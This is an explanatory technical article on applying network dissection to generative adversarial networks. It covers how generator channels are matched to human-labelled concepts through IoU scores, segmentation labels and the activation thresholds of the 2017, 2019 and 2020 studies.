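# Network dissection of generative image models: comparing a generator's channels with human-labelled concepts

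## What is being compared, and why a generator is a special case

Network dissection is a method for labelling the parts of an image-processing neural network with human words. It records where in a picture one small part of the network is active, and compares those places with the places where people, or a program trained on people's labels, have marked an object such as a tree, a window or a sofa. If the overlap with trees is high enough across many pictures, the part is labelled "tree". Researchers at MIT built the method for classifiers, which assign photographs to categories, and later applied it to generators, which turn random numbers into images that resemble photographs. Such a generator is trained on photographs without labels for the objects in them, so a close match between one of its parts and the trees in its images would suggest that training had produced something like an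 internal variable for trees.

### Units, feature maps and overlap

A computer stores a colour image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids and produces another stack. Each output grid comes from one filter, a small block of weights that is learned in training and typically covers 3×3 positions in every input grid. At each position, the filter multiplies the numbers it covers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In the generators discussed below, this function leaves positive sums unchanged and divides negative sums by five. The filter uses the same weights at every position to fill the output grid.

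A unit, also called a channel, is one such filter. The grid it produces for one image is its feature map. The filter computes each entry from inputs near the same spot, so a high number in the upper left of the map concerns the upper left of the picture. The comparison depends on this shared layout. Feature maps are usually coarser than the image, so the researchers enlarge them to image size and choose a level above which the unit counts as active. This gives a mask, a yes or no for every pixel. The concept also has a mask, with a yes wherever the pixel belongs to a tree.

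Dissection compares the two masks by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If a unit is active on 3,000 pixels, trees cover 4,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both, the union is 5,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.4. The score ranges from 0 for masks that don't overlap to 1 for identical masks. It is lowered both by tree pixels where the unit is inactive and by active pixels outside the trees. For example, if trees cover a tenth of an image, a unit that is active everywhere in it covers every tree pixel but scores only 0.1. Dissection pools the pixels of many images before dividing, so a chance overlap in one image cannot produce a match.

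### Object units in classifiers

The method builds on an observation made before the score existed, that units in a network can learn to detect objects without being given object labels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues examined a network trained on 2.4 million photographs labelled only by scene, with 205 categories such as bedroom or art gallery. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most, cut out the active regions, and asked paid online workers to name the common theme. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a particular type of lamp. Another 115 units did not detect objects.

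Zhou and colleagues also had evidence about why units detected these objects and not others. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurs in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it is the most informative object for telling scenes apart. So the scene labels partly determined which objects the units detected. A bed helps to identify a bedroom, for example, so training a network to label bedrooms correctly also encourages it to develop a unit that detects beds.

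In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the human naming with a calculation. They assembled Broden, a collection of images whose pixels people had already labelled. They then recorded every unit's response to these images and scored every pairing of unit and concept by IoU. The paper gave the method its name, and the calculation made it practical to run on whole networks.

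It left open whether object units need scene labels. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) raise the possibility that a taxonomy of several hundred scene names might already carry the distinctions a network needs to pick out objects. Testing this requires a network trained without such names.

### Training a generator without labels

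A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two competing networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. The discriminator estimates whether an image is a real photograph or one made by the generator. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), where they compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

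In the standard form, D(x) is the discriminator's output for image x, between 0 and 1, and G(z) is the image that the generator makes from latent vector z. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following sum, and the generator to lower it:

average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random vectors

The first term is high when real photographs get outputs near 1, and the second is high when generated images get outputs near 0. For a fixed generator, the discriminator's best output for an image is the image's probability among the photographs, divided by the sum of its probabilities among the photographs and among the generated images. If the generator reproduced the distribution of photographs exactly, that ratio would be one half everywhere and the discriminator could do no better than chance. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs notes that the proof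 of convergence to this equilibrium assumes one can update the generator and discriminator directly as functions. Real training can only adjust the weights of the two networks, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will converge.

The training program adjusts the generator's weights using only the discriminator's output. Both networks are differentiable, meaning that their outputs vary smoothly with their weights, so the program can calculate how a slight change in any generator weight would change that output. The generator never receives photographs or words as input. Once training ends, the researchers discard the discriminator.

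"Unsupervised" here means that nobody outlined objects such as stoves in the training photographs, though people did help sort the photographs into categories. Most of the generators in this line of work learned from LSUN, a collection that Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) assembled from image searches. For each category, workers answered a yes-or-no question about the whole picture, such as "Is this a kitchen?", and a classifier trained on their answers sorted most of the remaining images, at roughly 40 images per human label. The collection has about a million images in each of ten scene categories.

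Researchers then train a separate generator on each category, for instance on 2.21 million images of kitchens or 1.26 million of church exteriors. Every kitchen image has the same label, so the label cannot help distinguish one from another. Sorting the images by category does determine which objects appear often, so the training images for a kitchen generator include many stoves. But the generator gets no stove labels and is not trained to tell kitchens from bedrooms, so neither can explain a unit that matches stoves.

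### The Progressive GAN

Nearly all the evidence on generators concerns one design, which Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. They began training with 4×4-pixel images, then repeatedly added layers to both networks to double the resolution until they reached full size. The earlier layers kept learning throughout. Karras and colleagues did this so that the networks could learn the large-scale structure of the images before the fine detail. Instead of the sum above, they mostly used an objective based on the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated images, but the two networks still compete in the same way.

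The version that Bau and colleagues dissected turns a latent vector of 512 numbers into a 256×256 image through 15 convolutional layers. It has two layers at each resolution and a final one that mixes the last feature maps into red, green and blue.

| Layers | Grid of each feature map | Units per layer | Image pixels per grid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 | 64×64 |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 | 32×32 |
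| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 | 16×16 |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 | 8×8 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 | 4×4 |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 | 2×2 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 | 1×1 |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (the colours) | 1×1 |

Descriptions that give the same network 14 internal layers leave out the last row. The most important layers in what follows are the fourth and fifth, which the papers call layer4 and layer5. Both have 512 units, on an 8×8 grid in layer4 and a 16×16 grid in layer5. Each cell of a layer4 map corresponds to 32×32 pixels, which limits how closely a mask from that layer can follow the outline of a tree.

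### Information and encoding

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2019, is the central paper on generators. In a generator, the layers up to and including a chosen layer compute that layer's output r (all its feature maps together) from the latent vector z. The remaining layers compute the finished image x from r alone, so r determines whether x contains a tree.

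Information about a class of object c must be present in r, so Bau and colleagues ask "how such information is encoded in r". Containing the information is not enough to count as representing c. The 512 random numbers in z also determine whether the image will contain a tree, but no one would say for that reason that they represent trees.

Network dissection looks for explicit representation of a concept such as trees, which is a stronger condition than the layer containing the information needed to draw them. A layer represents trees explicitly if the drawing of a tree at a given location in the feature maps depends mainly on the values of a small set of units, U, at that location and hardly at all on the layer's other units. The information could instead lie in patterns across all 512 units, with each unit contributing to trees, walls and sky, and only the later layers separating them.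 A search that tests one unit at a time would then find nothing, even though the layer would still fully determine every tree in the output. A failure to match is therefore weak evidence about what a generator has learned.

On the paper's project page, Bau, Zhu and colleagues say that a computer could compose a scene from objects it knows, or it could memorise an image and replay one like it. The contrast is useful but too sharp, since a network could also combine stored fragments without having any variable for a whole object. They conclude only that the networks have learned "some aspects of composition".

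Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, had already argued that both the generator and the discriminator learn a hierarchy running from object parts to scenes. But the discriminator needs only features that separate real images from generated ones, and if the generator draws convincing trees, recognizing trees may not help. The researchers chose to examine the generator because it has to represent everything that goes into the picture.

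### The order of cause and effect

A classifier receives an existing image, so a unit can become active because the image shows a lamp, and "lamp detector" is a fair name for that unit. A generator computes its feature maps before it produces the image. Bau and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of unit 381 in a kitchen generator, which is active where lamp shades appear. When the unit becomes active, the later layers have not yet drawn a lamp shade for it to detect. The papers sometimes call such units "detectors" anyway, but "matched unit" is safer because it means only that the two masks overlap.

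In an earlier paper, *Generating Videos with Scene Dynamics*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and Torralba (2016) trained a GAN on unlabelled video and found one unit that responds to people and another that responds to train tracks. The 2017 dissection paper shows the people unit in its opening figure, beside a lamp unit and a bicycle-wheel unit from two classifiers. The video network extends a still photograph into a short clip, and both units are in its encoder, the part that reads the photograph, so the people unit responds to people who are already in the picture. The finding is relevant evidence that object units can arise without object labels, though Vondrick and colleagues add that not all the units had a recognisable meaning. It does not show how a network draws a person from random numbers.

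When a classifier unit's activity overlaps with the trees in a picture, the network has detected something about the picture, but its final answer may not use that information. A generator's unit is active before the image exists, so a unit that overlaps with trees may help cause them. The overlap alone doesn't show this, because the unit's activity and the trees both come from the same latent vector. The unit could be active wherever other units are about to produce a tree, while the later layers give its output no weight. Researchers can check this directly by setting the unit to zero and running the rest of the network.

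Researchers can dissect a classifier by feeding it photographs that people have already marked up by hand. A generator takes no photograph as input, and each image it makes is new, so there are no hand-drawn tree outlines to compare its units with.

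## The concept labels: from hand-marked images to a segmentation network

For classifiers, the hand-drawn outlines come from Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Bau and colleagues merged five collections to make it, because no single one covered concepts at every level from colours to whole scenes. ADE20K and Pascal-Context mark objects in photographs, Pascal-Part marks parts such as a cat's legs, OpenSurfaces marks materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset names textures. ADE20K also supplies parts and the names of scenes.

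| Category | Classes | Source of the labels | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | Computed from the pixels | 59,250 |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives the total as 1,197 classes, although the rows add up to 1,376. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Some words may count twice in the rows but only once in the total. For example, "door" can be an object in a room or a part of a cabinet.

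Each class in Broden corresponds to an English word. Bau and colleagues merged labels that were synonyms across the collections, but excluded 29 synonyms as too general. "Machine", for instance, can mean a car, but a class with that name could include many other things. They also ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", and dropped any class with fewer than 10 images.

The classes overlap, so one pixel can carry several labels. Pascal-Part has a label for the left front leg of a cat. If a pixel with that label is black, it belongs to the Broden masks for "cat", "leg" and "black". The first two labels come from an outline that a person drew, but a program assigned the third. The program gives every pixel one of eleven common colour names, based on a classification of how people perceive colours.

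Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, so the mask for "kitchen" covers every pixel of a kitchen photograph. Most images have no labels for some categories. For example, an OpenSurfaces photograph may show a chair that isn't outlined, because that collection labels only materials. To avoid counting such gaps as errors, Bau and colleagues score a unit against a concept only on images with at least one label from the concept's category.

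### How consistent the human outlines are

ADE20K is the most important of the five collections. It contributes to three of the six categories, and its photographs later helped train the network that labels generated images. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how a single expert annotator outlined the objects in about 25,000 photographs. The annotator had no fixed list of names and added one whenever something new appeared. This produced 2,693 classes of objects and background regions, and 476 classes of parts.

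To check consistency, Zhou and colleagues had the expert annotator mark 61 of the images again six months later. On average, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label both times. The outlines differed in 5.7% of pixels and the names in 6.0%, for example when a large car was a "car" in one round and a "truck" in the other. In the remaining 5.9%, the annotator had outlined an object in only one round. Two outside annotators, who marked 20 images, disagreed with the expert annotator on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. Most of the 58.5% came from objects that that outside annotator had not outlined.

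In this research, "tree" largely means whatever one careful person outlined as a tree. Even a unit that activated exactly where there were trees would therefore have an IoU below 1 against these outlines, as would a second set of outlines by the same annotator.

### Labelling images that nobody has marked

A generator doesn't take photographs as input, so using Broden with it would require an encoder, a second network that finds a latent vector for a given photograph. The generator could then redraw photographs that people have already marked. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues mention encoders but say they add complexity and errors. For example, if the generator redrew a tree slightly out of place, the tree would no longer fit its hand-marked outline.

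Bau and colleagues instead label the images after the generator has made them. They feed the generator random latent vectors, record each unit's feature map, and pass the finished image to a segmentation network, which predicts what each pixel shows. The method relies on human labels indirectly, because the segmentation network was trained on photographs that people had labelled.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced that network in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* to recognise scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures together. A shared stack of convolutional layers processes the image at several resolutions, and a separate branch predicts each kind of label. The branches for objects and parts combine all the resolutions, while the one for materials uses only the finest. Because each image collection has only some kinds of label, every training step draws images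 from one collection and adjusts only the layers used to predict that collection's labels.

Xiao and colleagues trained the segmentation network on Broden+, a cleaned-up version of Broden with 57,095 images. ADE20K supplies only 22,210 of these, so Bau and colleagues' description of the network as trained on ADE20K is incomplete. The material labels, for example, come from OpenSurfaces. The accuracy figures that Bau and colleagues quote in 2020 are those that Xiao and colleagues measured on Broden+. The generator studies therefore draw on much the same human labels as the 2017 classifier study, but through a network trained on them.

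The clean-up shortened the list of concepts. Xiao and colleagues merged similar classes and kept only objects that appear in at least 50 images and cover at least 50,000 pixels, which left 335 of them. The generator studies then used these vocabularies:

| Category | Broden+ | *GAN Dissection* | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 335 | 336 | 335 |
| Parts | 152 | 29, plus constructed halves | 1,452, including constructed halves |
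| Materials | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Colours | none | none | 11 |
| Textures | 47 | none | none |
| Scenes | 365 | none | none |

Scene labels would be of little use for a generator that makes only images of kitchens. The segmentation network was weakest on textures, naming the right one in only 35.1% of test images. The eleven colours don't need the network, since a program can read them from the pixels of a generated image, as it does for a photograph. Even a unit that closely follows something gets no correct label if that thing is outside the vocabulary.

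In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues also use the segmentation network, instead of hand-drawn outlines, to label the photographs they show to a classifier. Because the same segmentation network labels the same list of concepts for both the classifier and the generator, their matched units are easier to compare. But the segmentation network was trained on photographs, so it may be less accurate on the generator's images.

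### Half-objects as extra classes

Most of the 1,452 part classes are halves of objects, which a program computes geometrically. Wherever the segmentation network marks a connected patch of "chair", the program draws the smallest upright rectangle around the patch (its bounding box) and uses it to define the top, bottom, left and right halves of the chair as four more classes. Bau and colleagues do this for every object class in both generator studies. Four halves for each of 335 objects make 1,340 classes, which would leave 112 for parts that people had named.

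An extra class such as "top half of an oven" is meant to catch units that specialise in a part of an object that the human labels don't name. Without it, a unit active on exactly the upper half of every oven would look like a mediocre oven unit, scoring about 0.5 against "oven" because its mask misses half of the oven pixels. The same unit scores 1 against the extra class.

The halves depend on position, though, not on the function of an object's parts. The bottom half of a chair may contain its legs, but if a table hides the legs, it contains the lower part of what is still visible. Two chairs that touch in the picture form one patch, and the left half of that patch may be a whole chair. A match with such a class shows that the unit is tied to a position within the object, but not that it follows a part a person would name.

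The added classes also make each unit more likely to match a concept. Broden's 234 part classes excluded positions such as "left" and "top", but the generator studies include many of them. So the number of part units in a generator isn't comparable with the number the 2017 paper found in classifiers.

### What labelling errors do to a score

Xiao and colleagues also used IoU to measure the segmentation network's accuracy, comparing its predicted masks with human ones on photographs it had not trained on. The mean IoU over classes was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials, which is low for a network used as a standard.

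The segmentation network's labelling errors can raise or lower a unit's score. Suppose sofas cover 1,000 pixels in a set of images, and the network marks 600 pixels as sofa, 500 of them correctly. The network's own IoU is 500 divided by 1,100, or 0.45. A unit that is active on exactly the 1,000 true sofa pixels also scores 0.45 instead of 1, because the comparison uses the predicted mask. A unit that is active on exactly the 600 pixels the network marked scores 1, although it misses half of the sofa area.

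Labelling errors can change a unit's score for a concept by at most one minus the labeller's own IoU for that concept. This is because one minus the IoU behaves like a distance between masks, so going from one mask to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Both units in the example reach this limit, with a change of 0.55. If the labeller's IoU for a class were 0.8, no score for that class could be off by more than 0.2. At the 23.4% average for objects, the limit is 0.77, which rules out very little.

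Accuracy varies widely between classes, which the mean IoU does not show because it gives a rare object the same weight as walls and floors. The same network labels 77.1% of object pixels correctly. When Xiao and colleagues trained their design on ADE20K's object labels alone, with fewer classes, its mean IoU was 41.2%. Zhou and colleagues found that a similar network was most accurate on sky, buildings and roads, and least accurate on small things such as blankets, trays and glasses. A unit's match with buildings is therefore more reliable than a match with trays, where a low score may result from the segmentation network's errors.

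If the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to where a unit is active, they will usually lower the score of a unit that tracks its object well. Mistakes that coincide with the unit's activity are more troubling because they raise its score. The segmentation network uses the surrounding scene as well as the pixels it is labelling. When Xiao and colleagues added a module that pools information from across the image, mean IoU on ADE20K rose by nearly 5 percentage points. If a patch is blurred where a bed would normally stand, such a network might label it "bed" based on the rest of the room. A generator unit that is active wherever beds usually stand would then match the label even if the generator had drawn no recognisable bed.

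These errors affect comparisons between layers of one generator less, because every layer is compared with the same predicted masks for the same images. Comparing two generators is riskier if one produces worse images, because the labels for those images may also be worse.

### When the generated images are unrealistic

Bau and colleagues dissected a WGAN-GP, an older kind of GAN, that had been trained on bedroom photographs. The dissection labelled some of its units "sky", "ground" and "building", which bedrooms don't normally contain. When they inspected the units, they found some that were most active on distorted images, and concluded that the distortions had caused the segmentation network to mislabel what was in the images.

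The segmentation network can label a smear as "sky" even if it resembles nothing in the training photographs. This is partly because Xiao and colleagues left regions without an object label out of the training objective, so the network never learned to output "none of these" for an object. If the network labels similar smears as sky in many images, and one unit is active on them, the unit gets a good score for sky because it does overlap with the wrongly labelled regions. Pooling over many images doesn't help, because the mistake recurs in all of them.

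Bau and colleagues' repair uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how much a collection of generated images differs from a collection of real ones. A program passes every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records a list of numbers from one of its late layers. For each collection, it then calculates the average list and how the numbers vary together. The FID is the squared distance between the two averages plus a term for the difference in variation. It is zero when the averages and the variation both match, and a higher value means less realistic images.

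The FID normally gives one number for a whole generator. Bau and colleagues adapted it to single units to find those that cause visible flaws. They generated 200,000 images, picked the 10,000 that activated a given unit most, and compared these with 50,000 real images. This selection is skewed even when the images are good, since the images that most activate a window unit will show rooms with large windows. Most units still had good scores, and a few stood out as bad.

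For the bedroom generator, they calculated a similar score for each unit and ignored the labels of units with an FID of 55 or higher. This removed the spurious "sky", "ground" and "building" labels from the results.

The filter discards units but does not change the predicted masks. A unit below the cut-off can still have a wrong label, particularly if the distortion is too small to affect whole-image statistics. The filter can also discard a unit that does respond to beds if the generator draws them badly. Bau and colleagues add that a suitable cut-off depends on the kind of images the generator makes, so 55 is not a general standard.

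## How a channel is matched to a concept, step by step

After the segmentation network has labelled the generated images, the rest is mostly counting pixels. A program compares every unit in a layer with every concept in the vocabulary and gives each unit at most one label. Bau and colleagues published three versions, in 2017, 2019 and 2020. All three calculate the overlap in the same way, but they use different thresholds for when a unit counts as active. For a common object, the choice of threshold can change the score by a factor of ten or more.

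### From random numbers to two masks

The program first draws random latent vectors, using a normal distribution for the Progressive GAN. The example scores in *GAN Dissection* come from 1,000 images, each generated from its own vector. The program runs the generator on each vector and saves the image and the feature maps of the layer under study. Layer4 has 512 maps per image, each with 8×8 values.

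To compare a map with the image, the program enlarges the map to the image's size by bilinear interpolation. It places the map's 64 values on an evenly spaced grid and fills in each pixel between them with a weighted average of the four nearest values, weighting closer values more. For classifiers, Bau and colleagues placed each value at the centre of the unit's receptive field, the part of the input photograph that can affect that value. A generator has no input photograph, so the program places each value at the centre of its grid cell.

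The program then sets a separate threshold for each unit, because some units produce much larger numbers than others. In the 2020 version, a unit's threshold is the highest value it exceeds at 1% or more of all positions in all images. A sample of 1,000 images at 256×256 has 65.5 million pixels, so each unit is active on about 655,000 of them. The 1% applies to the whole sample, so a unit can be active on a fifth of one image and nowhere in the next ten.

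Each unit's threshold depends on its values across the whole sample, so the program goes through the images twice, first to set the thresholds and then to count pixels. On the second pass, it applies the threshold to each enlarged map to get the unit's mask. The mask doesn't record how strongly the unit is active, so a pixel just above the threshold counts as much as one at the unit's highest peak.

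The segmentation network's prediction for the same image supplies the concept's mask.

### Counting the overlap

For each unit-concept pair, the program counts three sets of pixels over all the images: those where the unit is active, those that belong to the concept, and those where both are true. The union needed for the IoU is the sum of the first two counts minus the third, because that sum includes the shared pixels twice.

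Suppose there are two images of 100 pixels each, and only the first contains trees:

| | Tree pixels | Active pixels | Both | At least one | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 0.40 |
| Image 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Pooled | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |

The program uses the pooled figure, 10/30, or 0.33. Averaging the scores of the two images would give 0.20 instead.

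Averaging handles images without trees badly. The second image scores 0 whether the unit is active on 5 of its pixels or on 50, so the average is 0.20 in both cases. If the unit is active on none, the score is 0/0, which is undefined. With pooling, the total score is 0.40 if the unit is active on none of the second image's pixels, 0.33 if it is active on 5, and 0.13 if it is active on 50. One drawback of pooling is that an image full of trees affects the total more than an image with one small tree.

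The program repeats the calculation for every pair. The 2020 version has 1,825 concepts, so a layer of 512 units requires 934,400 scores.

### From scores to labels

Each unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this IoU is above the cut-off. Otherwise, the unit remains unlabelled. A unit can exceed the cut-off for several concepts, such as "chair" and "bottom half of a chair", but it still gets only one label.

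The label depends on the whole sample, so it can differ from what a person would guess from the unit's strongest responses. Bau and colleagues describe a unit in a living-room generator that people labelled "sofa" after looking at the 20 images that activated it most. The program labelled it "ceiling" because across 1,000 images the unit was active on ceilings more often than on sofas.

One way to summarise a layer is to count its matched units, and another is to count the distinct concepts among their labels. In layer4 of the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units match sofas, which adds 65 to the first count but only one to the second. In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared layers and networks by the number of distinct concepts, which they called "unique detectors".

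### The three published versions

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Classifiers | Generators | Both |
| Concept masks | Hand-marked images | Segmentation network | Segmentation network |
| One threshold for each | Unit | Pair of unit and concept | Unit |
| Activation threshold | Exceeded by 0.5% of the unit's values | Maximises mutual information divided by joint entropy | Exceeded by the top 1% of the unit's values |
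| Score cut-off | IoU above 0.04 | IoU above 0.05 and pixel accuracy above 0.75 | IoU above 0.04 |

The three papers also write the IoU differently. If M is the unit's mask for an image, and S is the concept's mask for the same image, the formulas are:

2017: IoU = sum of |M ∩ S| ÷ sum of |M ∪ S|

2019: IoU = average of |M ∩ S| ÷ average of |M ∪ S|

2020: IoU = probability that a pixel is in M and S ÷ probability that it is in M or S

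Here ∩ means the pixels in both masks, ∪ means the pixels in at least one, and the vertical bars mean the number of pixels. The sums and averages run over all the images. An average is the sum divided by the number of images, and a probability is the sum divided by the total number of pixels. These divisors cancel between the top and bottom of the fraction, so all three formulas give the same number for the same masks.

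The important difference is therefore in the thresholds, which can be written as:

2017: choose T so that P(a > T) = 0.005

2019: choose t to maximise I(M; S) ÷ H(M, S)

2020: choose the largest t for which P(a > t) ≥ 0.01

In these formulas, a is the unit's value at a position, P is the share of positions where the condition holds, and I and H are the mutual information and joint entropy of the two masks. In 2017, Bau and colleagues measured P on the coarse maps before enlarging them.

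### How the 2019 threshold works

For a pixel picked at random from all the images, the joint entropy, H, measures the combined uncertainty about whether the unit is active there and whether the pixel shows a tree. It is zero if every pixel gives the same pair of answers, and reaches its maximum of 2 bits if all four combinations are equally common. The mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one answer reduces the uncertainty about the other. It is zero if knowing whether the unit is active doesn't help to predict whether the pixel shows a tree.

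If p is the share of pixels with a particular combination of answers, and q is the share one would expect if the two answers were unrelated, the formulas are:

H = −sum of p × log₂ p

I = sum of p × log₂ (p ÷ q)

Both sums run over the four combinations. For example, q for "active and tree" is the share of active pixels times the share of tree pixels. Dividing I by H gives the information quality ratio, which ranges from 0 when the masks are unrelated to 1 when each mask fully determines the other.

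In the two-image example, 5% of the 200 pixels are both active and tree, 5% are active only, 5% are tree only, and 85% are neither. This gives a joint entropy of 0.85 bits and a mutual information of 0.09 bits, for a ratio of 0.107. Suppose that lowering the threshold makes the unit active on 100 pixels, including 19 of the 20 tree pixels, and that lowering it further makes the unit active everywhere:

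| Active pixels | Of these, tree | I ÷ H | IoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.107 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 19 | 0.056 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The 2019 rule picks the first of these thresholds. It can't pick the last one as long as any other threshold has a ratio above zero, because the last one produces a mask that covers the whole image. That mask is the same at every pixel, so it gives no information about where the trees are, and its mutual information is zero however much of the image they cover.

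Choosing the threshold with the highest IoU wouldn't give this protection. Suppose trees cover 60% of all pixels and a unit's activity is unrelated to them. If the unit is active on half of the pixels, its IoU with trees is about 0.38. Lowering the threshold until the unit is active everywhere raises the IoU to 0.60, even though the mask is now the same for every image. A rule that maximised IoU would pick this useless mask and give the unit a high score for trees.

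Mutual information doesn't distinguish a unit active on trees from one active everywhere except on trees. Both have a ratio of 1, because the trees' location can be worked out exactly from either one. The IoU cut-off of 0.05 rules out the second unit, which has an IoU of 0, but it can miss less extreme cases. Suppose trees cover half of the pixels and a unit is active on 60% of all pixels, mostly outside the trees, so that only 15% of all pixels are both active and tree. The IoU is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, which is well above the cut-off.

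The unit fails the second cut-off, which requires a pixel accuracy of 75%. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels where the two masks agree, whether both have a yes or both have a no. Here it is only 20%. This cut-off would be of little use alone. If trees and the unit's activity each cover 2% of pixels and never overlap, the masks still agree on 96% of pixels, because most pixels have a no in both.

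Bau and colleagues choose the thresholds on one set of images and calculate the IoU on another. They select a threshold for every pair of unit and concept, and with so many pairs, some thresholds would fit chance patterns in the images used to choose them. Scoring the units on those same images would make the matches look better than they are. Separate images are easy to get from a generator by drawing new latent vectors. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short record of an invited talk, gives the same threshold rule and the same two cut-offs.

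### How the choice of threshold limits the score

If the threshold leaves a unit active on a fixed share of pixels, its IoU with a common object has an upper limit. Suppose trees cover 20% of all pixels, and every pixel where the unit is active shows a tree. The unit couldn't be more accurate about where it is active, but it is active on only a small part of the trees:

| Version | Share of pixels where the unit is active | Highest possible IoU with trees | Cut-off |
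|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 2019 | Adjustable, up to 20% in this example | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2020 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

This unit would get no label under the 2017 rule and would only just qualify under the 2020 rule. Under the 2019 rule, it could get a perfect score if its activity followed the trees closely at some lower threshold. A fixed threshold makes it impossible to match a concept that covers more than a certain share of the pixels, about 12.5% with the 2017 settings and 25% with the 2020 settings. This affects large areas such as walls and sky much more than lamps or door handles.

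Scores from different papers are not directly comparable because the thresholds differ. In the 2019 study, a unit in a dining-room generator has an IoU of 0.34 with tables. With the 2020 threshold, it could only get that score if tables covered less than 3% of all pixels, which is unlikely in images of dining rooms. An airplane unit in the 2020 classifier has an IoU of 0.09, but it may still follow airplanes as closely as the dining-room unit follows tables.

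The fixed thresholds have two practical advantages. Each unit has the same mask for every concept, so one picture can show where the unit is active, whereas in the 2019 version a unit can have one mask for "table" and another for "chair". In 2020, Bau and colleagues also use the same thresholds for the classifier and the generator, which removes one source of difference between the two networks' scores.

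The choice of score cut-off also changes how many units match. Bau and colleagues reported in 2017 that different cut-offs changed the number of matched units in every network, but not how the networks ranked. This supports using the counts to compare networks dissected in the same way, but a unit scoring just above 0.04 isn't necessarily a good match, since even an unrelated unit overlaps with a concept to some extent.

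### How finely a unit can outline an object

Interpolation smooths the edges of a layer4 mask but doesn't add detail within the map's 32×32-pixel cells. Every interpolated value is a weighted average of nearby cells, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. The peaks of the enlarged map are therefore always at the centres of cells, and every separate active region in the mask includes at least one centre.

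Suppose a lamp covers 16×16 pixels and lies midway between four cell centres. If the unit is equally active in all four cells, the mask includes at least the 32×32 square between their centres. The lamp fills a quarter of that square, so the IoU can't exceed 0.25. In layer5, the centres are 16 pixels apart, so the same lamp would exactly fill the square between four of them, and a unit there could have an IoU close to 1.

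Thin objects are also difficult to match. For example, if the legs of a chair are 4 pixels wide and 20 pixels apart, a mask from layer4 that covers the legs will usually also cover the gaps between them. The generator can still draw separate legs because later layers work on finer grids. But covering the gaps lowers the unit's matching score, even if its activity causes the legs to appear.

The grid also affects comparisons between layers, because the earliest layers have the largest cells. If no units in layer1 match small objects, layer1 may not represent those objects separately, or its grid may be too coarse for the overlap to reveal that it does. This matters less for large areas such as ceilings, because an error of a few dozen pixels along the edge changes their IoU less.

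### Running the method on a new generator

The code for the 2019 study is open source. Its instructions, which also appear in the *GANDissect* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, give a single command that dissects three layers of the living-room generator. The command produces a web page of labelled units with example images, and a data file of the units' scores. As written, it uses 1,000 images, and its running time is proportional to that number.

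To dissect a different generator, a user has to supply:

- a function that loads the trained generator in PyTorch, the software library in which the code is written
- the names of the layers to examine, which need to produce feature maps
- a set of latent vectors, which the code can draw automatically if the generator takes normally distributed numbers
- a different segmentation network, if the default one doesn't suit the images

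The last item is likely to be the most work. For example, the default network would be little use for a generator of medical scans, so the user would have to find or train a network that can label organs. Training one requires images in which people have marked the organs. The generator needs no retraining, because the code only reads its feature maps and images.

Users can also set the activation threshold as a fixed share of the unit's values, as in the 2017 and 2020 versions, or have the code choose it using the information quality ratio. With the ratio, the code tries 100 thresholds for each pair of unit and concept, from one that leaves the top 0.1% of values active to one that leaves them all active. It ignores concepts that cover less than 0.1% of pixels, because so few pixels can't give a reliable estimate. It also labels each unit with the concept that has the highest ratio, whereas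 the paper describes ranking concepts by IoU.

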